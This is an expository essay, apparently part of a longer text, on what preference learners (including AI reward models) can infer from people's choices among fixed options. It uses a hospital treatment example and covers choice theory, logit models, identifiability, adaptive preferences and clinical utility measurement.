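# Learning People's Values from Choices Among a Fixed Set of Options

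## What a learner sees when a user picks from a menu

Preference learning uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Economists, market researchers and clinicians practised it long before developers of artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it to build machines that act on people's behalf. Someone other than the chooser usually writes the list of options, and that list limits what anyone can learn from the choice.

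Suppose a hospital uses a decision tool that offers a seriously ill patient two treatments. Treatment A gives her a better chance of long survival but often leaves lasting side effects, while treatment B is milder and somewhat less effective. When she picks A, the tool records her choice and raises its estimate of how much she cares about survival relative to comfort. That estimate will shape the next recommendation she gets.

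In this example, the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system in front of users and decides which options to offer them. The patient is the chooser. The learner is the part of the software that estimates what she values from her pick, or the human analyst who does this from the records. The hospital may buy the software from a company unfamiliar with the ward, so the people who write the list of treatments may never have spoken to the people who program how the software interprets the patient's choice.

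### The menu, the considered set and the assumed set

The menu is the set of options offered to the patient, A and B. The considered set contains the options on the menu that she notices and weighs. The assumed set contains the options the learner believes she chose from. Ideally the three sets are the same, but they can easily differ.

Suppose her surgeon has talked about A for twenty minutes and she never scrolls down to B. The menu and the assumed set are both {A, B}, but her considered set is only {A}. The learner will infer that she considered B and rejected it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes the same mistake in a grocery shop that stocks two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive pack, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that she likes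 flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The assumed set can be wrong even when the patient has read the whole menu. Suppose there is a third option, C, which is regular monitoring with treatment only if the disease advances. The software company's database lists C for this illness, but the hospital has switched it off because the clinic lacks staff for the follow-up visits. The patient weighs A and B and picks A. Her considered set matches the menu, but the assumed set is {A, B, C}, so the learner records that she refused monitoring even though nobody offered it to her.

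The learner can also make the opposite error and leave out an option that the patient sees. This happens if the hospital adds C to the screen but the learner keeps using the old list. If the patient picks C, the mistake is immediately apparent because the learner had ruled out that choice. If she considers C but picks A, the mistake goes unnoticed, and the learner misses evidence that she prefers A to monitoring.

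Of the three sets, the hospital's records reliably include only the menu, and only if someone logged it. The considered set is in the patient's head. A programmer chooses the assumed set, perhaps without realizing it. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a wrong assumed set sometimes did no harm on average and sometimes led the learner to infer the opposite of the truth.

### Preferences, utilities and values

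A preference ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the word can mean a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is best all things considered. These can conflict, as when a patient judges a treatment best but dreads it and doesn't turn up for it.

A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. People usually justify such numbers with a family of theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which prove that a utility function can represent any ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality. Standard utility functions require that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always can. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating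 to a country with material security but no political freedom. A patient weighing years of life against the ability to speak may also be unable to rank her options. If the screen shows only A and B, she will pick one anyway, and her recorded choice will look the same as that of a patient who was sure.

Medicine has worked with utilities since the 1950s. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose doctor could prescribe growth hormone. The drug has some probability of adding two centimetres to his height, and the utility is how much someone values that gain. The boy may think it worth two years of daily injections while his insurer does not. They argue that a decision analysis is only as valid as its list of outcomes is complete, however well the clinician measures everything else.

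"Value" is harder to define. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, take a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor: values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open for business and intimate, but only the intimacy is a value, because it concerns something the chooser cherishes. By this definition, the patient's wish to remain the person who looks after her grandson would count as a value, but her wish for a clinic on her bus route would not.

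Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, does not distinguish values from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. They gathered the papers by following citations to four influential works, at least three of which are about training on human feedback, so the sample probably leans toward preferences. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the sampling alone is unlikely to explain figures this high.

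Convenience is a large part of why researchers ask people to choose between fixed options. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip without anyone writing down what a good backflip is. In some domains, people also found it easier to compare clips than to score them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to a language model with a team of about 40 contractors. They said the model followed the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and declined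 to call these preferences "human values".

The main objection is that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) write in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preference models capture "the what of a choice, not the why". A person who puts career ahead of relationships produces the same data whether she is driven by ambition or by pressure from her family. One patient picks A because she wants to see her grandson grow up, another because her son insists on it, and a third because the clinic for A is on her bus route. If the tool only has to predict choices between A and B, the difference may hardly matter. It matters a great deal once the hospital can also offer monitoring. The first patient would probably refuse it, while the third might gladly accept if her local doctor can do the check-ups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that without the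 reasons, a model is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways that person would endorse.

Defenders of preferences can reply that choices are observable and comparable. Anyone can check that the patient picked A, and an analyst can compare ten thousand picks from the same menu. Reasons are harder to compare because people give them in interviews, in their own words, and some psychologists deny that the reasons people give are what moved them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists accessible data and a long history of study in welfare economics among the advantages of learning from behaviour, before turning to the method's problems.

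Edelman and colleagues answer that the possible comparisons are endless, so someone must select a few to ask about, and selecting them well already requires a theory of what people care about. To find out whether a man holds integrity as a value, for example, one must know to ask him to choose between telling the truth and being kind. In the hospital, whoever wrote "A or B" had already decided that survival against side effects was the trade-off worth asking about, so a patient who cares most about dying at home has no option that reflects this. The reply therefore works as a defence of picks as evidence, but it does not establish that a system should aim to satisfy the preferences behind them.

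How useful the evidence is depends partly on the stakes. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, or would choose in a hypothetical case; a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice with real consequences. A healthy visitor gives a stated preference when the tool asks her to imagine having the illness, while a patient reveals a preference when she picks a treatment that a nurse then books. Real consequences give people a reason to choose carefully, but they limit the data to situations people actually meet. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* notes that this is a problem for emergencies, which are rare but may be where the moral stakes are high. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that even a real choice, such as clicking on a link, may neither benefit a person nor show what she values.

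### The logit choice rule

To get from a pick to an estimate, the learner needs a rule that connects utilities with choices. If people always took the option they wanted most, one pick would settle the ranking of A and B, and one slip of the finger would settle it wrongly. Many learners therefore allow for error with the logit choice rule, which AI researchers often call Boltzmann rationality:

P(c from C) = exp(βu(c)) / Σ exp(βu(c′))

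The left side is the probability that the person picks option c from the set C, and u(c) is the utility of c. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, which makes every term positive. The sign Σ adds up the terms for every option c′ in C, including c itself, and dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β (beta) measures how closely choices follow utility. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always picking the option with the highest utility.

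If A has a utility of 1 for the patient and B has a utility of 0, with β = 1, then the term for A is 2.718 and the term for B is 1. Dividing 2.718 by their sum, 3.718, gives 73% for A, which leaves 27% for B. With β = 2, A rises to 88%. Only the gap between the utilities matters, so utilities of 101 and 100 also give 73% at β = 1. The data therefore fix utilities only up to an additive constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain for choices between two options in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

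The learner uses the rule to infer the patient's values from a pick. It starts with a probability for each description of the patient, multiplies it by the chance that such a patient would have made that pick, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability on each of two descriptions: a patient who puts survival first, for whom A is worth 1 more than B, and a patient who puts comfort first, for whom B is worth 1 more than A. The patient picks A, which had a 73% chance under the first description and a 27% chance under the second, so the learner raises the probability of "survival first" to 73%.

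Now suppose that she never saw B. If she knew of only one option and had to take something, she would take that option whatever her values were. Her pick therefore had a probability of 1 under both descriptions, and the right estimate is still 50%. The hospital's log is the same whether or not she saw B. The estimates in the two cases differ only because a different set is used as C in the formula, and a learner can only use the assumed set.

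When C has exactly two members, the logit rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that they had rediscovered a formula Ernst Zermelo worked out in the 1920s to rate chess players. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the version for menus of any size from the axiom that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available.

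Language model developers use the two-option case to train on human comparisons. A labeler sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, scores each answer and is trained so that the gaps between scores predict the labelers' marks as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the basis of the most common objective for reward models.

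The formula gives a likelihood simple enough to compute, but few people who use it think it describes how the mind works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that using the model does not mean claiming that human values are literally a single number. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human raters still make some mistakes no matter how large the difference in quality is. With that correction, the patient's 73% becomes 71%.

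The formula for a menu of A and B does not contain the utility of C, so the patient's pick alone gives no reason to revise the tool's estimate of how she feels about monitoring. To estimate C's utility, learners also assume that a person's utility for an option depends on features it shares with other options. Reward models rely on this assumption when they use a single scoring function for all answers, which, as Fang and colleagues explain, is how they can predict preferences between answers to prompts that no labeler has seen. The hospital's tool can do the same. If it models the patient's utility as a weighted sum of survival and comfort, her pick of A changes the weights, which the tool then uses to estimate her utility for monitoring. If she actually chose A because of the bus route, that estimate is baseless, and the record of her choosing A over B won't show the error. Yet a tool that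 could only predict repeats of old menus would be of little use to a hospital whose treatments change, so the hospital needs to know when a pick from a menu supports a conclusion about options that were not on it.

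## What choice theory says a menu can reveal

Economists have studied what one choice implies about another since 1938, when Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers' behaviour without the concept of utility. The research that followed, called revealed preference theory, specifies which patterns of choice a single ranking of the options can explain. Most of its results assume that an analyst knows what the same person would pick from many different menus, but the hospital's tool never has that much information.

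### From picks to a ranking

Suppose the patient would pick A if the screen showed treatments A and B and a third option, C, for monitoring. If the hospital then removed C, it would be odd for her to switch to B, because she had already picked A over B. Contraction consistency rules out this switch by requiring that someone who picks an option from a menu also picks it from any shorter menu that still contains it. The weak axiom of revealed preference is a similar condition on pairs of options. If she picks A from a menu that includes B, she never picks B from a menu that includes A.

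Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state the basic result in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. If the record includes one pick from every possible menu, the two conditions are equivalent, and choices satisfy them if and only if there is a ranking such that the person always picks the highest-ranked option available.

To see why, suppose she picks A from {A, B} and B from {B, C}. She can't pick B from all three options, because contraction consistency would then require her to pick B from {A, B}. She can't pick C either, because she would then have to pick C from {B, C}. So she picks A, and by contraction consistency she also picks A from {A, C}. Her picks from pairs therefore follow the order A, B, C, and her pick from the full menu is the top option in that order. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of options.

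The proof depends on her pick from the full menu. Suppose an analyst knows only that she picked A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking fits those picks, but they don't violate the weak axiom, because no two of the menus share more than one option. For records with gaps like this, analysts need a stronger condition, the congruence axiom, which also rules out contradictions that run through a chain of menus. Marcel Richter showed in 1966 that choices come from a ranking exactly when they satisfy this axiom, as Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) explain in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*.

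Three options make four menus of two or more, and ten options make 1,013, but the hospital shows its patients only one menu. All the conditions above have the form "if she picks this from one menu, she will (or won't) pick that from another", so a pick from a single menu cannot violate them. Her pick therefore can't show whether she has a stable ranking. If the tool is built on the assumption that she does, there are six possible rankings of three options without ties, and her pick of A over B eliminates three of them. The remaining three are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B, which put monitoring (C) last, second and first, respectively.

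The logit choice rule makes a related assumption about odds. Dividing the probability of A by the probability of B cancels the sum over the menu and leaves

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(u(A) − u(B))).

This ratio depends only on the two options being compared, so adding or removing a third leaves it unchanged. Luce derived the rule from this axiom, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The name can be confusing because many economists, including Rubinstein and Salant, use it for contraction consistency, which concerns definite picks rather than odds.

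The assumption about odds fails most plainly when two options are nearly the same. Economists usually illustrate this with commuters who choose between a car and a bus and then get a second bus that differs only in colour. Suppose 73% of patients in the hospital pick A and 27% pick B, and the pharmacy then starts to stock A from a second manufacturer. The logit rule predicts that each version of A will get 42% and that B will fall to 16%. It is hard to believe that so many patients would give up the milder treatment just because the harsher one now has two manufacturers. Choices from the menu {A, B} alone provide no evidence for or against the assumption.

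A complete and perfectly consistent record of choices can still mislead. Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who receives the files of two candidates, stacked in alphabetical order, and ignores the contents because he likes to take the file on top. His choices maximise a ranking of positions in the pile, not of candidates. In a more extreme example, a person consistently picks whatever makes him least happy, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb, and his choices also pass every test of consistency. Rubinstein and Salant distinguish the ranking that describes someone's behaviour from the one in his mind, and see no reason to assume that the two match. They also recommend that analysts use observable information beyond the menu and the choice, such as the order of the list. For example, if a hospital always prints A above B, it can't tell whether a patient who picks A wants A or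 just takes the first option listed.

### The last apple

Few people would defend taking the top file on principle, but some violations of contraction consistency look sensible. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest offered a basket with one apple left. She would enjoy it, but taking the last one is rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Removing the second apple changes her choice from an apple to nothing, although both remain available.

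In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. The longer menu changes her mind because she learns something about him from it. Luce and Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner orders fish in a restaurant that seems to serve only fish and steak, then hears that frog's legs and fried snails are also available and switches to steak. In his experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook a steak properly.

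Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the apple case from the steak case. The guest's criterion itself depends on the menu, because nobody can state the rule about the last apple without mentioning what else is in the basket. The diner's criterion is the quality of the steak, which has nothing to do with snails, and the menu affects only his information about that quality. Both effects can occur in hospitals. A patient may avoid the most expensive treatment on any list because she doesn't want to seem demanding. Another may see that the screen now includes hospice care, conclude that her doctors expect her to die soon, and switch from A to B, even though she minds the side effects as much as before.

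People may also object to the menu itself. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses an example that Sen published in 1997. A reader might well choose the government's newspaper when several are on sale, but if the government bans all the others, he refuses to read any newspaper in protest. We can infer a good deal about his values from this refusal, but very little about the quality of the government's paper.

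Sen concluded that judging whether choices are consistent requires information beyond the choices themselves, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He was arguing against economists who treated the axioms as a definition of rationality, but the problem is more serious for a learner with one fixed menu. An economist who watches the guest choose from both baskets sees her choice reverse and has a reason to ask why. But a learner that only sees baskets with one apple never observes the reversal, so it will infer with growing confidence that she doesn't like apples.

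Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, accepts Sen's conclusion that one must look beyond the choices but doubts that the examples refute contraction consistency. The reversal in the tea case depends on the order of the offers. If the acquaintance mentions cocaine first and later offers only tea, she will presumably still stay at home, since she now knows what sort of person he is. The inconsistency disappears once she has learned all she can from the menus. Baccelli acknowledges that this answer has a drawback, since it treats the menus as clues about one true situation, though one could also treat each as a separate hypothetical case. For the hospital, the answer implies that a log of menus and picks needs dates. A patient who saw hospice care on the screen in March may choose differently in April, when the screen again shows only A and B.

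The guest can take the last apple without being rude if the host has already had some fruit. She may take the apple on one occasion and nothing on another, even though the basket looks the same both times. Baccelli also imagines a twin for each of Sen's choosers, who makes the same picks with the same initial beliefs but doesn't care about manners. The guest's choices are coherent while her twin's are not, but a learner who sees only their picks can't tell them apart because their records are identical.

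### Repairing the axioms

Choices that seem inconsistent can become consistent when the options are described more fully. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, discusses another of Sen's examples, a person who always chooses the second-largest piece of cake. She takes the smaller of two pieces, but when someone adds a third, larger than both, she takes the piece she had passed over. Her picks reverse if we identify the pieces as physical objects, but stay the same if we describe them by size rank. Neumann argues that a proper description includes every feature the chooser needs to apply her rule, and that Sen's inconsistencies disappear under such descriptions.

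Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, reply that this saves contraction consistency only trivially. If "tea where tea is the only offer" and "tea where cocaine is also on offer" are different options, the short menu is no longer part of the long one, so no pick could violate the condition. Their objection is convincing for the tea but seems too strong for the cake. "Largest piece" and "second-largest piece" appear on both the menu of two and the menu of three, so the person could still violate the condition by taking the largest piece from one menu and the second-largest from the other. Baccelli made this point himself in 2013.

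The framework of Bhattacharyya and colleagues shows that whether choices count as consistent depends on how the options are described. For each option, the analyst specifies which menus are equivalent. "An apple from a basket of two" and "an apple from a basket of ten" might count as the same thing, while "the last apple" counts as something else. Treating all menus as equivalent brings back the original axioms and Sen's violations of them, while treating every menu as different allows any choices to pass. Useful descriptions lie in between, and the framework takes the equivalences as given.

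This flexibility limits what a learner can predict. If picking A from {A, B} and picking A from {A, B, C} are unrelated acts, the hospital's log contains no information about what the patient will choose once monitoring is added. To use her old choices to predict her new ones, the learner must assume that the difference between the menus doesn't matter to her in the relevant way. That assumption is a claim about what she cares about, and her picks from the old menu can't support it.

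Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are and add the norm to the model. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each a menu and an option the norm forbids on it. For the guest, the list has one pair, the menu {nothing, apple} and the apple. Her pick then only has to be at least as good as the options the norm permits. When she takes nothing from the basket with one apple, she reveals no preference between nothing and the apple. When she takes an apple from the basket with two, she reveals that she likes it at least as much as nothing. The two picks now fit one ranking, and Bossert and Suzumura prove which modified axioms guarantee such a fit in general.

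This repair is attractive if the learner knows the norm, because choices among the options the norm permits still count as evidence. Suppose a patient believes that one must never refuse what the surgeon recommends, and the surgeon recommends A. Then A is the only permissible option, so her choosing it should not change the learner's estimate of her values, just as if she had never noticed B. The learner can get this right by applying the logit rule to the permissible options instead of the whole menu.

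Someone has to supply the list of forbidden pairs, however, because it can't be inferred from the picks alone. If the learner can assume any norm, it can explain every possible record by treating everything except the actual pick on each menu as forbidden, and it learns nothing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that a later paper by Bossert and Suzumura, which takes the same approach, assumes people never break a norm. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango, but leave the last pear because he cares less about pears.

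To account for the choice of the mango, a learner could model the utility of the last apple as its taste minus the rudeness of taking it. If the learner sees some baskets with one apple and some with several, it can estimate taste and rudeness separately. If every basket has one apple, it can estimate only the difference. A guest who assigns 2 to the taste and 3 to the rudeness would then make the same choices as one who assigns −1 to the taste and 0 to the rudeness.

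The tea example needs a different explanation, since no norm forbids drinking tea. Bossert and Suzumura suggest distinguishing what appears on the menu from what the chooser expects to get. When the acquaintance offers only tea, she thinks she may be having it in a respectable house or in one where people use cocaine. After he offers cocaine, only the second possibility remains, and she ranks it below staying at home. Her preferences haven't changed. But a learner can use this explanation only if it knows her beliefs as well as her choices. If she declines the tea, she may be nearly certain that he uses drugs and mind a little, or only suspect it and mind a lot.

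Some people violate contraction consistency because of the procedure they use to choose. Rubinstein and Salant show that a learner who guesses the procedure correctly can still infer its components. In their example, a traveller first crosses out any hotel for which another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then chooses among the rest by a more complicated rule. Suppose he prefers hotel c to hotel a, and a to b, but b has more stars than c and a lower price. From {a, c} he chooses c. From {a, b, c} he crosses out c because of b, then chooses a. Adding b changes his choice from c to a, which makes no sense if he is assumed to follow a single ranking. An analyst who suspects the two-step procedure can infer from this reversal that b eliminates c. The analyst can also test this suspicion, because such a traveller will never choose c from a list that includes b. But the inference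 requires choices from lists with and without b, so an analyst who saw him choose from only one list could not distinguish him from someone who follows a single ranking.

### Two weights and one equation

Now suppose that none of these complications arise. The patients have no manners to observe, learn nothing from the menu, and follow the logit choice rule exactly. The tool also knows the form of their utility function:

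utility = w1 × months gained − w2 × treatment burden

The weight w1 measures how much they value an extra month of life, and w2 how much they mind each point on a ten-point scale of burden. Treatment A gains 5 months with a burden of 6, while B gains 3 months with a burden of 2. Thousands of patients who all share the same weights have chosen between the two, and 73% picked A. As the hospital's earlier figures showed, a share of 73% corresponds to a utility gap of 1 when β is 1. The gap between A and B is 2 months and 4 points of burden, so

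2w1 − 4w2 = 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns. It is satisfied by the weights (0.5, 0), which describe patients who don't mind the burden at all, and by (4.5, 2), which describe patients who mind it a lot but value survival even more. Both predict that 73% will pick A, so more picks from this menu can't show which is right. Statisticians say the weights are not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not fix their values.

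The difference matters once the hospital considers monitoring. If monitoring (C) gains 2.5 months with no treatment burden, the utility of B minus the utility of C is 0.5w1 − 2w2. With weights of (0.5, 0), this difference is 0.25, and the logit rule predicts that 56% of patients would pick B over C. With weights of (4.5, 2), it is −1.75, and 15% would pick B. The table adds an intermediate pair of weights and the share of patients who would choose monitoring if the hospital offered all three options.

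| Weights (w1, w2) | A over B | B over C | C from the menu of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 73% | 56% | 17% |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 73% | 44% | 26% |
| (4.5, 2) | 73% | 15% | 61% |

A manager can't use the log to estimate how many nurses the monitoring clinic will need, because 17% and 61% fit it equally well.

Most patients preferred A, so two more months were worth four more points of burden to them. The picks therefore show that they value avoiding a point at somewhere between zero and half a month. Choosing C over B means giving up half a month to avoid two points, which is worthwhile if a point is worth more than a quarter of a month, so the answer to the hospital's question changes in the middle of that range.

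A different menu would resolve this. If the hospital offered some patients B and C, their choices would give a second equation, and the two equations together would determine both weights. But the new menu must offer a different trade-off. Suppose the hospital introduces treatment D, which gains 7 months with a burden of 10, and offers it against A. The gap is again 2 months for 4 points, so the equation is the same and the formula predicts 73% again. Offering D against A could at best show that the assumed formula is wrong, if the share came out differently.

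Software rarely reports that the picks can't determine the weights. Many learning methods break ties by selecting small weights. Given enough picks from {A, B}, a method that minimises the sum of the squared weights will settle near (0.1, −0.2), which satisfies the equation but implies that patients enjoy the burden of treatment. If the programmer rules out negative values, the method will settle near (0.5, 0) instead, which implies that patients are indifferent to the burden. In both cases the estimate reflects how the software was set up, but it will look very precise because it is based on thousands of picks.

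The example also assumed that all patients share the same weights. If each patient chooses only once, the 73% could equally come from a mixed population in which nearly three-quarters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. A tool that advises individual patients should treat these cases very differently, because the average weights fit no one in the mixed population.

An attribute that doesn't vary across the menu drops out of the calculation. Suppose patients also care about being treated at home, which adds a third term to the utility function, w3 × home, where home is 1 for care at home and 0 for care in hospital. Both A and B require a hospital stay, so the term is 0 for each. If the hospital delivered both at home, the term would add w3 to each and cancel when the learner takes the difference. Either way the learner gets the same equation as before, and w3 could be 0, 10 or −10. The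 hospital could therefore collect choices between A and B for years from a patient who cares most about dying at home without finding any sign of that wish. The missing weight matters when the options differ in where care takes place. If monitoring takes place at home and w3 is 3, patients with weights of (0.5, 0) will pick B over C only 6% of the time, instead of 56%.

### When people come to want what is on offer

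The discussion so far has treated the patient's values as fixed and considered how much a menu can reveal about them. But a menu that stays the same for long enough may also change them. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preference formation" for the process by which people stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing to or noticing.

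Sen had a more serious form of it in mind when he criticised economists for measuring welfare by satisfied desires. People who have long lived in deprivation, such as landless labourers or wives in oppressive households, may train themselves to want no more than seems possible and to take pleasure in small comforts. They will then score fairly well on a measure based on desire. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. They then began to demand better conditions.

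Suppose that nobody in the hospital's district has been able to get care at home for twenty years. Patients have seen their parents and neighbours die on the ward and have come to think of it as the proper place to die. If the hospital now adds home care to the screen and hardly anyone picks it, the deployer may conclude that it was right to leave it out. Extending the menu has accurately revealed w3, as it was supposed to, but the old menu may have produced that value.

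But some adjustments are not distortions. A runner who develops heart disease and takes up gardening would be worse off if she kept longing for marathons, and after a few years she may love her garden for its own sake. Elster distinguished sour grapes from the deliberate shaping of one's desires that the Stoics recommended. Everyone's tastes also form within limits of income, place and upbringing, so if such limits discredited a preference, very few preferences would count. A learner that disregarded the gardener's contentment would replace her idea of a good life with its designer's. Nussbaum openly accepts part of this risk. She argues that governments should secure a list of central capabilities for everyone, including people who haven't asked for them, though she leaves individuals free not to use them.

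The harder cases depend on whether a person would keep her preference if she knew how she had acquired it and could really choose the alternative. Elster suggested that a preference that exists only because an option was out of reach should fade once the option becomes available, whereas one based on experience of both options should last. A hospital could test for this by offering home care for several years and paying particular attention to patients who have seen a relative receive it. If these patients choose the ward as often as everyone else, the deployer has some reason to believe that patients in the district really want it. Records from the years when the ward was the only choice can't provide this evidence, because they look the same for patients who were content with the ward and patients who were resigned to it.

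## How clinicians measure what patients value

A hospital that only watches patients choose between two treatments can't tell what they would give up to be cared for at home. It can learn more by asking them about hypothetical choices. Clinicians have done this for decades because a standard method of comparing treatments requires a number for how much patients value different outcomes, which clinical trials can't supply. The answers are stated preferences, so they may differ from what the same patients would choose in practice.

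### Probabilities from records, utilities from patients

Suppose treatment A gives a patient an 80% chance of living ten more years with lasting side effects, while treatment B gives her a 60% chance of living ten more years in full health. If either treatment fails, she dies soon. In medical decision analysis, an analyst lists the possible outcomes of each treatment, estimates each outcome's probability and assigns it a utility. The analyst then multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results to get the treatment's expected utility.

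Analysts usually give full health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If u is the utility of living with the side effects, A has an expected utility of 0.8u and B has 0.6. A is better for her if u is above 0.75, and B is better if it is below.

The 80% and the 60% come from earlier patients' records. Those records don't measure u, which depends on how much this patient minds the side effects. A doctor who recommends A simply because more people survive has in effect set u to 1 without asking the patient. Pauker and McNeil (1981) objected to the usual measures of a treatment's effectiveness, such as five-year survival and life expectancy, because they leave out what patients prefer.

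Such preferences can change which treatment is best. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, for whom surgery might improve five-year survival but carried an immediate risk of death. The patients were quite averse to that risk. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiation appeared to be the better plan for several patients.

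McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) then studied cancer of the larynx, for which radiation leads to lower survival than surgery but preserves normal or nearly normal speech. They interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 business executives) and calculated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices. That is seven or eight people, none of them patients, so it is weak evidence of how common the preference is among patients. Still, choosing treatments by survival alone would have gone against what those volunteers preferred.

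### The rating scale

The simplest way to estimate u is to ask the patient. An interviewer describes life with the side effects and asks her to score it from 0, the worst imaginable health, to 10, the best possible. Dividing a score of 6 by 10 gives a utility of 0.60. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of patients with cancer of the gullet, used a 100-millimetre line on which patients marked each health state with a cross.

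Patients find it easy to rate their health on a scale, but rating doesn't require them to give anything up. A patient can put a cross at 60 without considering what she would sacrifice to be rid of the side effects, so it is unclear how her answer bears on a decision that involves a sacrifice. Another problem is that the expected utility formula needs a scale on which death is 0, but a patient may be able to imagine health that is worse than death. If she takes that as the bottom of the scale, her rating measures the distance from that state instead of from death.

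The researcher writes the description and labels both ends of the scale. If the description doesn't mention whether the patient can still look after her grandson, she has to guess, and the form has no place to record her guess. If she has no idea what living with the side effects would be like, her only way to report that is to skip the question.

### The standard gamble

In the standard gamble, the interviewer asks the patient whether she would rather live ten years with the side effects for certain or take an imaginary treatment that gives her ten years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills her within days. The interviewer changes p until the patient finds the two options equally good.

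In the study of gullet cancer, interviewers showed the probabilities on a "chance board". They started with a 100% chance of perfect health, which anyone would accept, then switched to a 0% chance, which nearly everyone would refuse. They then alternated between high and low probabilities, a method called "ping-pong". *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* describes a computer version, which showed the risk by blacking out some of 100 faces on the screen and could change it in steps of one percentage point.

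Suppose the patient is indifferent when p is 85%. The gamble's expected utility is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, and since she considers the certain option equally good, u is also 0.85. This step relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that a person who obeys their axioms ranks gambles by expected utility. Many researchers regard the standard gamble as the gold standard because it is based on this theory and because real treatment also involves risk.

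With the patient's score of 0.85, A is the better treatment, with an expected utility of 0.68 against 0.60. But the analyst has fixed the prize, the penalty and the number of years, and no doctor will ever offer her this gamble. Some patients may refuse to bet their lives at any odds, perhaps for religious reasons or because a child depends on them. Such a patient will turn down the gamble even with a 99% chance of winning, so she gets a score of nearly 1, the same as a patient who barely notices the side effects.

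### The time trade-off

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the side effects. If the patient settles on seven, the utility is 7/10, or 0.70. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* works through the same numbers for a person with frequent headaches.

Here too, the researcher chooses the options. The computer program in the study of cognitive impairment gave every participant an imaginary life expectancy of 20 years, the longest it allowed, and changed the number of years in one-year steps, each worth 0.05 on the utility scale. Someone willing to give up six months but not a whole year could only score 1.00 or 0.95.

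Many people won't trade any time to avoid a mild condition. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* discusses the suggestion that they have a threshold below which years of life seem too valuable to sacrifice, even hypothetically. They may dislike the condition, but their refusal to trade gives it a score of 1.00, the same as perfect health.

The results also don't show when participants were uncertain. In a survey of mental health service users, professionals and the public, researchers offered the trade one year at a time and took the point of indifference to be where a participant could no longer choose. A participant may reach that point because the options seem equal or because they cannot compare psychosis with a shorter life, but the calculation produces an exact utility in either case.

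### When the instruments disagree

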